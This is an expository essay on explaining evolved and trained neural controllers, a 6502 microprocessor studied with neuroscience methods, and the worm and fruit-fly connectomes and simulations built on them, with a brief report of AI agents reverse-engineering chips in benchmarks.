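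Cliff and colleagues wrote that almost none of the networks they had analysed had clearly identifiable structure. C1 was a partial exception, because unit 2's control over the spin vaguely resembled a scheme that human designers use, in which one layer of behaviour overrides another. They still concluded that their analysis had succeeded, and saw no reason why their methods, suitably extended, should fail in more complex domains. The analysis did succeed, but C2 has only 16 units, which form 120 possible pairs. An analyst can follow signals through an unstructured network that small without first dividing it into parts with separate roles.

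The methods also worked on hardware. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers on a physical robot that hung from a gantry and received images from a camera. Each generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half. After about 18 generations, or 27 hours, one network could find a small white target and also follow a moving one, which was never tested during evolution. The analysis showed that the robot rotates until the target enters one patch of its visual field, then drives straight while the target stays there. It also showed that a software error had turned one of the touch inputs into a source of random noise, which the network used. Other controllers relied on incidental features of the room and chased patches of reflected light on the walls when the researchers moved the starting position or the target.

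None of these papers records how long the analysis took, so it is unclear from them whether it took longer than the search. They show that three researchers could explain several evolved controllers within a couple of years while also building the equipment and running the experiments.

### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Randall Beer, of Case Western Reserve University, evolved networks to develop methods for analysing them. In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents* (2002), he compared them to the frictionless planes of physics, as idealised cases for developing tools to handle the "often tangled, counterintuitive" arrangements that evolution produces. His fullest analysis is *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003).

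In Beer's simulation, a circle or a diamond falls from above, and an agent on the ground can move only left or right. The agent should finish beneath a circle and well away from a diamond. Each of its seven sensors measures the distance to the object along a different ray and feeds a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons that all connect to one another, and the interneurons feed two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor outputs sets the agent's velocity.

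The 14 neurons form a continuous-time recurrent neural network. "Recurrent" means that signals can loop back, and "continuous-time" means that activity changes smoothly rather than in steps. In the notation of Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper about the same kind of agent, each neuron *i* obeys

τᵢ × d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*g*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ)) + *I*ᵢ, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

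Here *y*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, *I*ᵢ is any input from a sensor, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*. The function σ converts the sending neuron's activation into an output between 0 and 1. The constants *g*ⱼ and θⱼ set how steeply and at what level it responds. The time constant τᵢ determines how quickly the neuron reacts. For example, a neuron with no incoming connections and a constant input of 2 moves towards an activation of 2, covering about 63 per cent of the remaining distance in each interval of length τ. The evolutionary search set all these constants.

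As the object fell, the evolved agent moved from side to side beneath it several times before either settling there or moving away, which Beer had not expected. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, describes how Beer explained this scanning. The simulation has 16 equations: 14 for the neurons, one for the agent's horizontal position and one for the object's height. Beer treated the agent and its environment as two systems that continuously affect each other. The agent's network turns sensor readings into motion, and the environment turns that motion into new sensor readings.

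For every position of the object relative to the agent, Beer calculated how the agent would move if its sensor readings stayed fixed. The network would settle, and the agent would move at a steady velocity either towards the object or away from it. He plotted these velocities on two coloured maps, one for circles and one for diamonds. In an actual run the readings keep changing, so the agent's velocity lags behind the one on the map. When the agent enters a region where the map shows the opposite direction, it reverses if it stays there long enough for its velocity to catch up. Otherwise it overshoots. The scanning consists of these reversals and overshoots. Differences between the two maps explain why the agent ends up beneath circles and away from diamonds.

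The maps also support predictions. Shrinking the central region makes the agent avoid objects more often, whether or not it should, and enlarging it into the regions around it makes the agent catch more. Beer then drew a separate map for each of four interneurons and found that they added up to roughly the map for the whole agent. The fifth interneuron seemed to play no significant role.

Beer's paper is 35 journal pages long, or two and a half pages for each neuron. This is only a rough guide to the effort, because some of those pages discuss what the results mean for theories of the mind and some develop methods that other researchers could reuse. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied agents with a harder task, which required selective attention. They judged that they needed to understand the trade-offs in the task itself before attempting a detailed dynamical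 analysis of any agent that performed it.

### Explanation without functional decomposition

Beer's explanation divides the system into an agent and an environment, and the ability to tell circles from diamonds belongs to neither alone. Beer wrote that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", because the distinction arises only as the agent moves around under the object. The explanation contains no circle detector, diamond detector or part that chooses between catching and avoiding, though someone dividing the agent by function might look for them.

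Zednik argues that systems like this can be explained mechanistically, by describing their parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. He treats the agent and the environment as the parts. The maps and trajectories describe how each affects the other, and an experimenter can use that description to change the behaviour. Some philosophers have argued that mechanistic explanation is impossible here because, when the parts constantly change one another, an analyst cannot credit any one part with a particular job. Zednik leaves open how far the method will extend to larger systems in which such mutual influence is more common.

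In *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on Beer's paper, De Pinedo and Noble accept that Beer found no internal representation of a circle or a diamond. They add that a reader who had only the equations would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to discover that the agent catches circles. Beer's analysis makes sense because he already knew what he had selected the agent to do. Anyone who runs an automated search has this advantage because they wrote the scoring rule. However, the moving-target tracker shows that a scoring rule can leave out some of what the winner can do.

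The philosopher Andy Clark questioned whether the approach would work for more complex agents. Beer's mathematics treats neural, bodily and environmental variables alike, and one of his most useful plots combines the object's height, its horizontal position relative to the agent, and the output of a single interneuron. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark imagines a child playing the same catching game who makes a wrong move, knows at once that it is wrong, and still fails to stop. Explaining this seems to require a distinction between what the child judges and what her hand does. The distinction doesn't apply to Beer's agent, which uses the same few neurons for everything. Clark suspects that in a system whose actions can conflict with its judgements, Beer's analysis would miss important structure, and researchers would find internal states that stand for the shapes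 after all.

Clark's objection is compatible with Beer's account of the agent he studied, but it suggests that the absence of a circle detector may be specific to very small networks. If so, larger networks could be easier to divide by function than Beer's results imply.

### Experiments on a similar agent

Beer introduced the circle-and-diamond task in 1996 but did not analyse the agent that performed it. In a paper responding to that work, Fitzpatrick evolved his own agents to Beer's specification, with a population of 100 over several thousand generations, and tried to find out how one of them worked.

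Networks of this kind are hard to analyse directly once they have more than two neurons, so he first experimented on the agent's behaviour and used the results to guide his study of the network. When he swapped the falling shape for another partway down, the agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough.

Fitzpatrick then varied the size of the shapes and found that the agent was responding to width. The circles had a diameter of 30 units, and the diamonds had sides of 30, which made them 30 × √2 = 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. The agent fled from a circle 42.4 units across as if it were a diamond, and it caught diamonds shrunk to a width of 30. Beer had speculated that the cue might be "smooth" versus "pointy". Fitzpatrick thought Beer's 1996 agent probably relied on width too, but he could not be sure, because evolution might have found a different strategy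 there.

To find out how the agent measured width, he let one sensor at a time register the opposite shape from the rest. Only two of the seven sensors mattered much. When the agent passed under a diamond, the periods in which these two sensors registered the object overlapped, but under a circle there was a gap between them. By lengthening or shortening the gap, he could shift the agent's behaviour gradually from catching to fleeing.

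He then tried to trace the mechanism through the neurons. Early in a run, one interneuron's activation differed slightly between circles and diamonds, but after much effort he could say only that it correlated with the object's width, as did every other neuron's. This is not surprising, because every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. He learned more by giving each interneuron a "kick" at different moments. Three of the five hardly reacted at any time, but a kick to either of the other two during a short critical period made the agent treat a diamond as a circle. When the object started on the other side, a different pair of neurons had this effect.

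Fitzpatrick's account holds for objects that the agent had never met, something Cliff and colleagues left largely untested in their own explanation. It is weaker on mechanism, because it identifies the critical neurons and moment but not how the neurons convert a gap into a decision. He connects this difficulty with Braitenberg's law, since evolution, rather than Beer, set the network's constants.

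Differences in wiring may explain why tracing worked on C1 but not on Fitzpatrick's agent. Size cannot, because C1 has 15 units and the agent has 14 neurons. Many of C1's units turned out to be irrelevant, and its veto connections switch other units fully off, which leaves a short chain of events to follow. Fitzpatrick's agent has 70 connections, including each interneuron's connection to itself. Their strengths all differ, except for the mirror symmetry between left and right, and nearly all the connections are active at once.

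Comparing many solutions to the same task can also be informative. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks* (2017), which studies agents that catch circles and avoid lines, looks for patterns across many evolutionary runs. It uses transfer entropy, a measure of how much one signal's past helps to predict another's future, to work out which neurons influence which during each part of the task. If the solutions fall into a few families, this kind of comparison might reduce the work of understanding many mechanisms for one behaviour.

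### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Engineers now usually produce robot controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network's connection strengths to increase a reward. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) applied methods much like Beer's and Fitzpatrick's to controllers of this kind. Their simulated four-legged robot had 12 motors, and its controller included a recurrent layer with 256 state variables. Two of the layers before it, with 512 and 256 units, have 131,072 connections between them.

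The researchers compared a controller whose training procedure looked back over 16 time steps with one whose procedure looked back over 4. The 16-step controller could recover from sideways pushes of about three times the robot's weight, while the 4-step controller was more fragile. The researchers searched each controller's recurrent layer for fixed points, states in which the layer would remain if its sensory input were zero. The 16-step controller had three and the 4-step controller had seven, including four that a small disturbance could move the network away from. With zero sensory input and a command to stand still, the 16-step controller kept the robot standing, while the 4-step controller made it step on the spot. This links the network's internal dynamics to its behaviour, but the evidence comes from one trained network of each type.

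Rush and colleagues also nudged the recurrent state while the robot walked, as Fitzpatrick had done with his neurons. A nudge along the direction in which the state was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, and one at right angles to it had almost no effect. Recordings, fixed points and nudges thus all worked on a much larger network, but they described only the whole population of units, not what any unit contributes or how the network computes the 12 motor commands. Rush and colleagues describe their work as a beginning. Their explanation of this larger network is coarser than the account of C1. That is what one would expect if explaining it in full detail had become too much work, though the researchers were also asking a different question.

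*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that there has been relatively little interpretability work in robotics compared with vision and language, and that one earlier attempt to match a controller's internal factors to logical rules dealt with a small system.

Another approach is to fix some of the structure before training begins. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) presents a controller for a simulated rat whose wiring follows circuits that biologists have identified in real animals. Training adjusts the controller until the rat can walk at various speeds and change gait. Each group of units corresponds to a known type of cell, so the researchers can remove one type and compare the result with what happens in animals. These removals reproduced known changes in gait and predicted others that biologists could test.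 Biologists did much of the work of understanding this controller when they worked out the circuits, and the method can be used only where someone already knows a suitable structure.

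## A microprocessor studied with the methods of brain science

Neuroscientists rarely have an independent account of how part of a brain works to compare their explanations with, but engineers have one for the machines they design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common methods of neuroscience to a computer chip to see whether they would lead to the explanation engineers already had. They wanted to escape a circular problem that Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*: researchers need the right data to tell whether a method of analysis works, but they need a tested method to tell whether the data would be useful.

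The Lego robot steered by living neurons was a similar test, but of a single wrong theory. Jonas and Kording used the chip to try a set of methods on one system.

### A chip that engineers can explain

The MOS 6502 ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari VCS games console. A team called Visual6502 stripped the casing off several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope. From the images they worked out how 3,510 transistors connect. They wrote a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run the original games.

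Jonas and Kording simulated the opening seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated each game as a behaviour, like one of three tasks an animal might perform while a neuroscientist records it. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

An engineer would explain the 6502 as a machine that repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and the instruction decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts on or off. The registers each hold one byte. The arithmetic unit adds or subtracts what the registers hold, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates of a few transistors each. This explanation is a functional decomposition into nested modules, like those in Hora's watches. An engineer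 can use it to see which parts do what and to predict what the chip will do with a program it has never run.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) describes how neurologists such as Paul Broca inferred the functions of brain regions from patients with brain damage. Jonas and Kording could damage every part of the chip in turn. They forced one transistor permanently on, started each game, and noted whether the chip drew the first frame.

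Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games, and 186 for one game only. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and no part of the chip is specific to a game. Yet by the usual logic of lesion experiments, some of those 186 transistors are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". If only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction before its first frame, damaging the transistors that decode it will stop only *Donkey Kong*, but would also stop any other game that used it. The experiment correctly shows that the game fails without the transistor, but does not show what the transistor does.

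### Recording the chip's activity

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the outside world, such as the angle of an edge. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the chip's activity and the screen's brightness both vary with the stage of the game.

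The researchers then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors did not appear to switch independently. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them independent, the shuffled data did not reproduce how often many transistors switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. But a simple processor also produces this pattern, so little can be inferred from it about the underlying mechanism.

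Averaging activity over small areas of the chip imitates an electrode that picks up many neurons at once. The averages contained rhythms that differed from area to area, and their mix of frequencies resembled a brain's. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, though some neuroscientists regard such rhythms in the brain as a clue to how its regions compute and communicate.

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal based on that second signal's own past. Applied to the area averages, it correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that receives arithmetic results) and that the decoder influences the chip's status bits. But it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. An analyst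 who did not already know the chip could not have told which of the indicated influences were real.

Dimension reduction summarises many signals as combinations of a few. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but the researchers could name the patterns only because they already knew what the 25 signals did. Knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory also does not explain how it executes an instruction.

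An algorithm that grouped transistors near three of the registers by their connections in the wiring diagram picked out some with a shared role, such as storing a value between clock ticks. It did not recover the hierarchy of registers, adders and gates.

### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

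The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain varies in its response to the same situation, rewires itself as it learns, and has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. A processor, unlike a brain, runs software that is separate from its hardware. This separation does weaken the lesion experiment, because the three games differ in their programs, not in the chip. But the brain's spare circuits seem to support Jonas and Kording's argument. If another circuit takes over when one fails, a lesion experiment will miss a part that normally performs the function, so the method should be less reliable on brains than on chips.

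Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, replies that damage to a brain may be more informative than damage to a chip, because it usually alters behaviour slightly instead of causing a crash. He also proposes a method that Jonas and Kording did not try. An analyst could apply voltages to one transistor until its operation was clear, then to small groups to discover the logic gates, then to larger circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram, the analyst might reach the engineer's explanation. This could well work on the 6502, but the analyst would have to decide which transistors belong together at each stage. Benster admits that nobody knows what the modules of the brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy of this kind.

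Jonas and Kording accept that three games are a poor sample of behaviour. A program that only repeated one addition would have made the lesions much easier to interpret. They did not use one because biologists can rarely get an animal to perform a single computation. People who study a circuit or a neural network can usually choose its inputs freely, so the experiment understates what they can achieve.

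### Combinations of lesions

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) repeated the lesion test on a network of 19 units, small enough to damage in many combinations. They evolved the network to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

Disabling unit 0 did no harm, but cutting only the connection from unit 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Unit 0 is the output for "do nothing". An input unit excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, "do nothing" overrides the other actions and the player freezes. If the excitatory input is also removed, unit 0 stays quiet and the network plays normally again. Biologists have also seen a second lesion repair the damage done by the first in cats and people.

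To deal with such cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among contributors. An element's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins the others, over all the orders in which the elements could be added. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network scores 20 when it has the excitatory input but not the self-connection, and 100 in the other three cases. Adding the self-connection raises the score by 80 if the input is present and by 0 if it is not, so its average is +40. The input's average is −40. Single lesions would make the self-connection look vital and the input irrelevant, even though the self-connection matters only when the input is present.

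A full calculation covers every combination of elements, which means 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, for 19 units and about 10¹⁰⁵⁷ for the 6502's transistors. The researchers therefore averaged over a random sample of 1,000 orderings. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that the values measure how much an element contributes and do not reveal a mechanism. They used the values to choose which few units to examine, then found the mechanism by recording those units' activity. Knowing that unit 0 meant "do nothing" also helped.

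Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a microprocessor, because they resemble brains more closely and nobody knows in advance how they work. Lindsay sees the second point as an advantage because researchers who already know the right answer may credit a method with a discovery that they supplied themselves. This may have happened when researchers labelled the six activity patterns on the 6502.

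When the right answer isn't known, researchers have to test a method by its predictions. Lindsay proposes four grades of result: uninterpretable, suggestive, definite enough to guide an experiment, and confirmed by that experiment. For example, a method might separate a digit-reading network's activity into a part that represents the digit and a part that represents noise in the image. If that separation is correct, removing the noise part should make the network more accurate. Only a confirmed result would count as understanding in the sense used here.

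### How engineers reverse-engineer chips

People do work out how unfamiliar chips operate, and the Visual6502 team relied on knowledge of chip design even to collect the data. Their photographs could not show a further 1,018 transistors, which hold a wire at a high voltage until another transistor pulls it down, so the team inferred them from the layout of the rest of the circuit.

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes how analysts recovered an algorithm from the configuration of an FPGA in the iPhone 7. They first grouped single-bit signals into the multi-bit words that a designer would have had in mind. They couldn't untangle the control logic by reading it, so they recorded the chip's inputs and outputs in a working phone and replayed them in a simulation. They ended up with equations for how data flows through the chip. Like Jonas and Kording, they combined recordings with a wiring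 diagram, but they knew what kinds of parts to look for. *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) similarly notes that engineers build chips largely from existing blocks that an expert can recognise, whereas biologists have little comparable knowledge of the modules in a fly's brain.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HWRE-Bench*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the bare physical layout of a small accelerator of about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes, the model identified the circuit's main stages and wrote a design that matched every output over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. A copy of the extracted wiring would also have matched, so the match alone doesn't demonstrate understanding. In another task, an agent was given a chip's specification and had to find eight defects planted in the chip. With one wording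 of the instructions, 33 per cent of its actions examined the chip's structure, and with another only 2 per cent did. It succeeded about equally often with both wordings, in six of nine runs and three of five respectively.

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures on how much recognising a circuit helps agents rebuild it. The agents had to rebuild 18 circuits by experimenting on the pins, without seeing inside. In 324 trials with unlabelled pins, they recognised the exact type of circuit 183 times and a broader class 24 times. Of these 207 trials, 51 produced a replacement that passed every test, while none of the other 117 trials did.

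Only 44 of the 183 exact identifications led to a full pass, so recognizing a circuit was far from enough. One agent rebuilt a network chip correctly except for its handling of the address 255.255.255.255, which the agent had never tried. In another 324 trials, Gou and colleagues told the agents what each circuit was for and what each pin did, and there were again 51 full passes. The link between recognition and success may exist partly because stronger agents are better at both.

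### What was scarce

Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could easily run any experiment. They lacked, or deliberately set aside, the idea that the chip contains parts such as adders and registers. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. A small team designed the chip, the 6502, over a few years, and most computer science students now learn how such a processor works. Anyone who can use the designers' concepts can understand it with little effort.

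The experiment therefore doesn't support the level claim, because Jonas and Kording tested a set of tools rather than trying to explain the chip by whatever means would work. The experiment also doesn't settle what happens as systems grow. Engineers can explain processors far larger than the 6502, because these too consist of nested modules with known roles. This weakens the argument in *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) that if these methods can't explain 3,510 transistors, they must also fail on an AI model with 175 billion parameters.

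No textbook lists the parts to look for in an evolved circuit or robot controller, so an analyst has to work out the concepts as well as take the measurements. Cliff and colleagues, for example, had to discover C1's switch for themselves.

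## Complete wiring diagrams of worm and fly nervous systems

Jonas and Kording began with a finished wiring diagram of their chip. Biologists who want one for an animal have to make it themselves. This diagram, called a connectome, maps all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Making it is part of the cost of understanding the animal, but it provides only data, and explaining how the nervous system produces behaviour is a separate expense. Someone who trains an artificial neural network gets the equivalent data free, because a file stores every connection strength.

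### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Its connectome, or neural wiring diagram, was published in 1986 and was the first for any animal. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes the decade of manual work behind it. Researchers printed electron-microscope images of successive slices and traced each neuron from print to print with felt-tip pens. The finished map combined pieces of several worms and contained about 10,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another.

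The worm's 302 neurons form only 45,451 possible pairs, few enough for one person to go through. Yet more than thirty years after the map appeared, biologists still disagreed about how the worm crawls. It moves by passing bends along its body. Most animals produce rhythmic movements using a central pattern generator, a circuit that generates a rhythm without rhythmic input. Some biologists doubted that the worm had one for crawling, because no circuit in its wiring would obviously oscillate by itself.

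Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2018), in *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, used a simulation to test whether such a circuit was possible. They identified and simulated a group of neurons that repeats along the worm's nerve cord. The map did not include the neurons' physiological properties, so they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for values that made the simulated activity resemble recordings from worms. A good fit shows that the wiring could generate the rhythm, but not that the worm generates it this way, because other values or another circuit might fit equally well.

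### What automation did to the cost of mapping

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a brain the size of a poppy seed. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The images came from more than 7,000 slices, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* (2024). Software aligned the slices, traced the neurons through them and detected the synapses. It sometimes fused two neurons or broke one into fragments, and people spent about 33 person-years finding and correcting these errors. Members of more than 50 laboratories shared this work with professional proofreaders and volunteers, some of whom came from an online game about tracing neurons.

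An earlier map of part of a fly's brain took 50 person-years to proofread and contained about 20,000 largely complete neurons, with 14 million synapses between them. Each person-year of proofreading therefore covered 280,000 synapses in that map and 1.65 million in the newer one, about six times as many. Counting neurons instead gives a tenfold improvement, but this exaggerates the gain because more than half of the neurons in the newer map are in the optic lobes, which process vision, and neurons there are on average a third as long as those in the central brain.

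Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, then mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Cell* published the work in September 2026. The map has 166,691 neurons. The researchers cut the tissue into 66 slabs, and seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image them. Proofreading took about 44 person-years, spread across 29 people and three years.

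Berg and colleagues also automated some of the proofreading. They trained a program on their proofreaders' decisions about whether two neighbouring fragments belonged to the same neuron, then applied it to small fragments that nobody had examined. They accepted about 200,000 of its proposed joins without checking each one, at an estimated error rate of 3 per cent. A person can handle about 200 such fragments a day, so the program saved roughly four person-years. These joins raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points. Januszewski and Jain, who develop tracing software at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that verifying and annotating the neurons in a map of a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

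Even a "complete" connectome has gaps. In the male map, both the sending and the receiving neuron are known for only 40.1 per cent of detected synaptic connections. Software and proofreaders assigned 94 per cent of the sending sites to a neuron but only 42 per cent of the receiving sites, many of which lie on twigs too thin to follow reliably. The female map has the same weakness, and raising its share of assigned receiving sites from 44.7 to 50 per cent would require proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments.

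The gaps matter less for strong connections, which consist of many synapses. If each synapse had an independent 40 per cent chance of appearing in the map, a connection made of one synapse would have a 60 per cent chance of being missed, compared with 0.6 per cent for a connection made of ten. The map would still usually show too few of the ten synapses.

Kyllmann and Keesey note that the first fly connectomes took about a decade to produce, as did the worm's, even though the adult fly has 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses. Better microscopes and tracing software made this possible. No comparable figures exist for the effort needed to explain how either nervous system works.

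### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome supplies only some of the values in an equation like the one for Beer's agent. It shows which neurons are connected and roughly how strongly, because a connection with more synapses is probably stronger. It doesn't give the constants that govern how each neuron responds.

Modellers also have to work out whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. For the fly, software predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and modellers assume that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. Even if the predictions are right, synapse counts can be misleading because synapses differ in strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse has ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Suppose a neuron receives ten excitatory synapses and five inhibitory ones. The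 net input is +5 if every synapse has a strength of 1, but −40 if each inhibitory synapse has a strength of 10. In the second case, a modeller who assumed equal strengths would wrongly predict that the neuron is active.

The fly maps also omit electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another, because the images are not sharp enough to show them. They omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. A connectome records one animal at one moment, so it can't show how connections change as the animal learns. A map of the brain also leaves out the body, whose muscles and sense organs determine what effect a pattern of neural activity has.

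The logic diagrams of Thompson's tone circuit were incomplete in a similar way. Masullo and Tripodi (2016) argue in *Crawling towards a map of the brain* that connectomes do not explain how a brain processes information but still constrain which explanations are likely or possible. For example, if no path connects two neurons, an explanation in which one signals to the other through synapses is wrong.

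### Hypotheses from the fly's wiring

Dorkenwald and colleagues used their map to propose how a fly keeps itself level. Besides its two large eyes, a fly has three small eyes on top of its head, called ocelli, which detect only a blurry pattern of light and dark. The researchers traced the wiring from the 273 light-sensitive cells in the ocelli to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Many neurons along the way receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and a closely matched amount of excitation from the one on the opposite side, so they should respond to a difference in light between the two sides. The researchers compare this arrangement to a Braitenberg vehicle that steers towards light, and they predict that it makes the fly roll until its ocelli face the light.

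The prediction about the ocelli is a hypothesis, but experimenters have confirmed others. Kyllmann and Keesey describe Dm3, a type of visual neuron that biologists had divided into two subtypes. Researchers found a third in the connectome, and the three subtypes line up with different axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. From the subtypes' connections, researchers predicted a circuit that detects shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later supported the prediction.

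In another case, the wiring suggested that two groups of neurons act as a toggle switch between two channels of information about fly-sized objects. The switch is also connected to neurons involved in aggression. When researchers used light-activated neurons to trigger aggression in living flies, the behaviour depended on the switch, as the wiring had suggested. These explanations assign roles to particular parts and predict the results of new experiments, so they count as understanding, though each covers only a small fraction of the brain.

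*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord. It shows that the neurons controlling a body part receive most of their influence from sensory cells in that same part, and that longer connections link these local loops. Neuroscientists had long supposed instead that a central controller in the brain decides what an animal does. Lee, one of the researchers, says in Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) that the map had shown "most of our hypotheses are too simple."

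The local loops resemble what Simon called a nearly decomposable system. If the fly's activity is as local as its wiring, biologists could study the control of one leg at a time and then add the interactions between legs. The fly would then be easier to understand than its number of neurons suggests.

### Simulations built on the fly's wiring

Researchers have also built simulations that take their wiring from the connectome and use other methods to fill in the missing values. The best-tested example simulates the fly's visual system. The public broadcaster BTPM (2024) names Turaga, Macke and Lappalainen among the simulation's makers. It covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons, according to *Embodied brain emulation* by Eon Systems, a company that later reused the model.

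The researchers assumed that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with the same multiplier for every connection between the same two cell types. With 64 types there can be at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 multipliers, far fewer than the number of individual connections. They then trained the network to detect moving objects in videos, because they assumed that this part of the brain evolved to do something similar. They did not train it to reproduce recordings of neurons, but its activity agreed with such recordings when they compared the two afterwards. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the network accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli.

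This agreement is better evidence than success at detecting motion, because many networks could detect motion with quite different internal activity. It suggests that the wiring and the task together narrow down the mechanism considerably. But the result is a trained network, and someone still has to explain how its neurons jointly detect motion.

A simulation of the whole brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues relies more heavily on the map. It treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The model gives every synapse the same basic strength and uses the predicted chemical to determine whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers activate the taste neurons that would start a feeding response and observe which others become active. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite the simulation as an example of predicting how neurons respond to taste.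 They also list ways to make such models more realistic, such as dividing large neurons into compartments that work partly independently. The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026) describes a more recent map of the taste pathways as a source of testable hypotheses about feeding.

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of the fly's nerve cord to find the kind of mechanism that biologists had looked for in the worm. They activated, one type at a time, the simulated neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The type that produced the strongest rhythm in the leg neurons was already known to be able to make a fly walk, which suggests that the simulation captured something real. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached the smallest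 circuit that still generated the rhythm. It had one inhibitory and two excitatory neurons. Nobody had previously known the structure of a circuit that generates a walking rhythm in any animal.

Unlike Jonas and Kording, who made single lesions, Pugliese and colleagues removed parts cumulatively, as Thompson had done when he clamped cells, and ended with a circuit small enough to follow. The circuit shows where the rhythm can come from, but not how the fly adjusts its steps to the ground.

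At the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that adds a body to the fly's wiring diagram. *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fly's Movements* (Xu Yue, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports that the team digitally reconstructed a fly's body and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other receptors to the matching sensory neurons, and used machine learning to link the wiring to movement.

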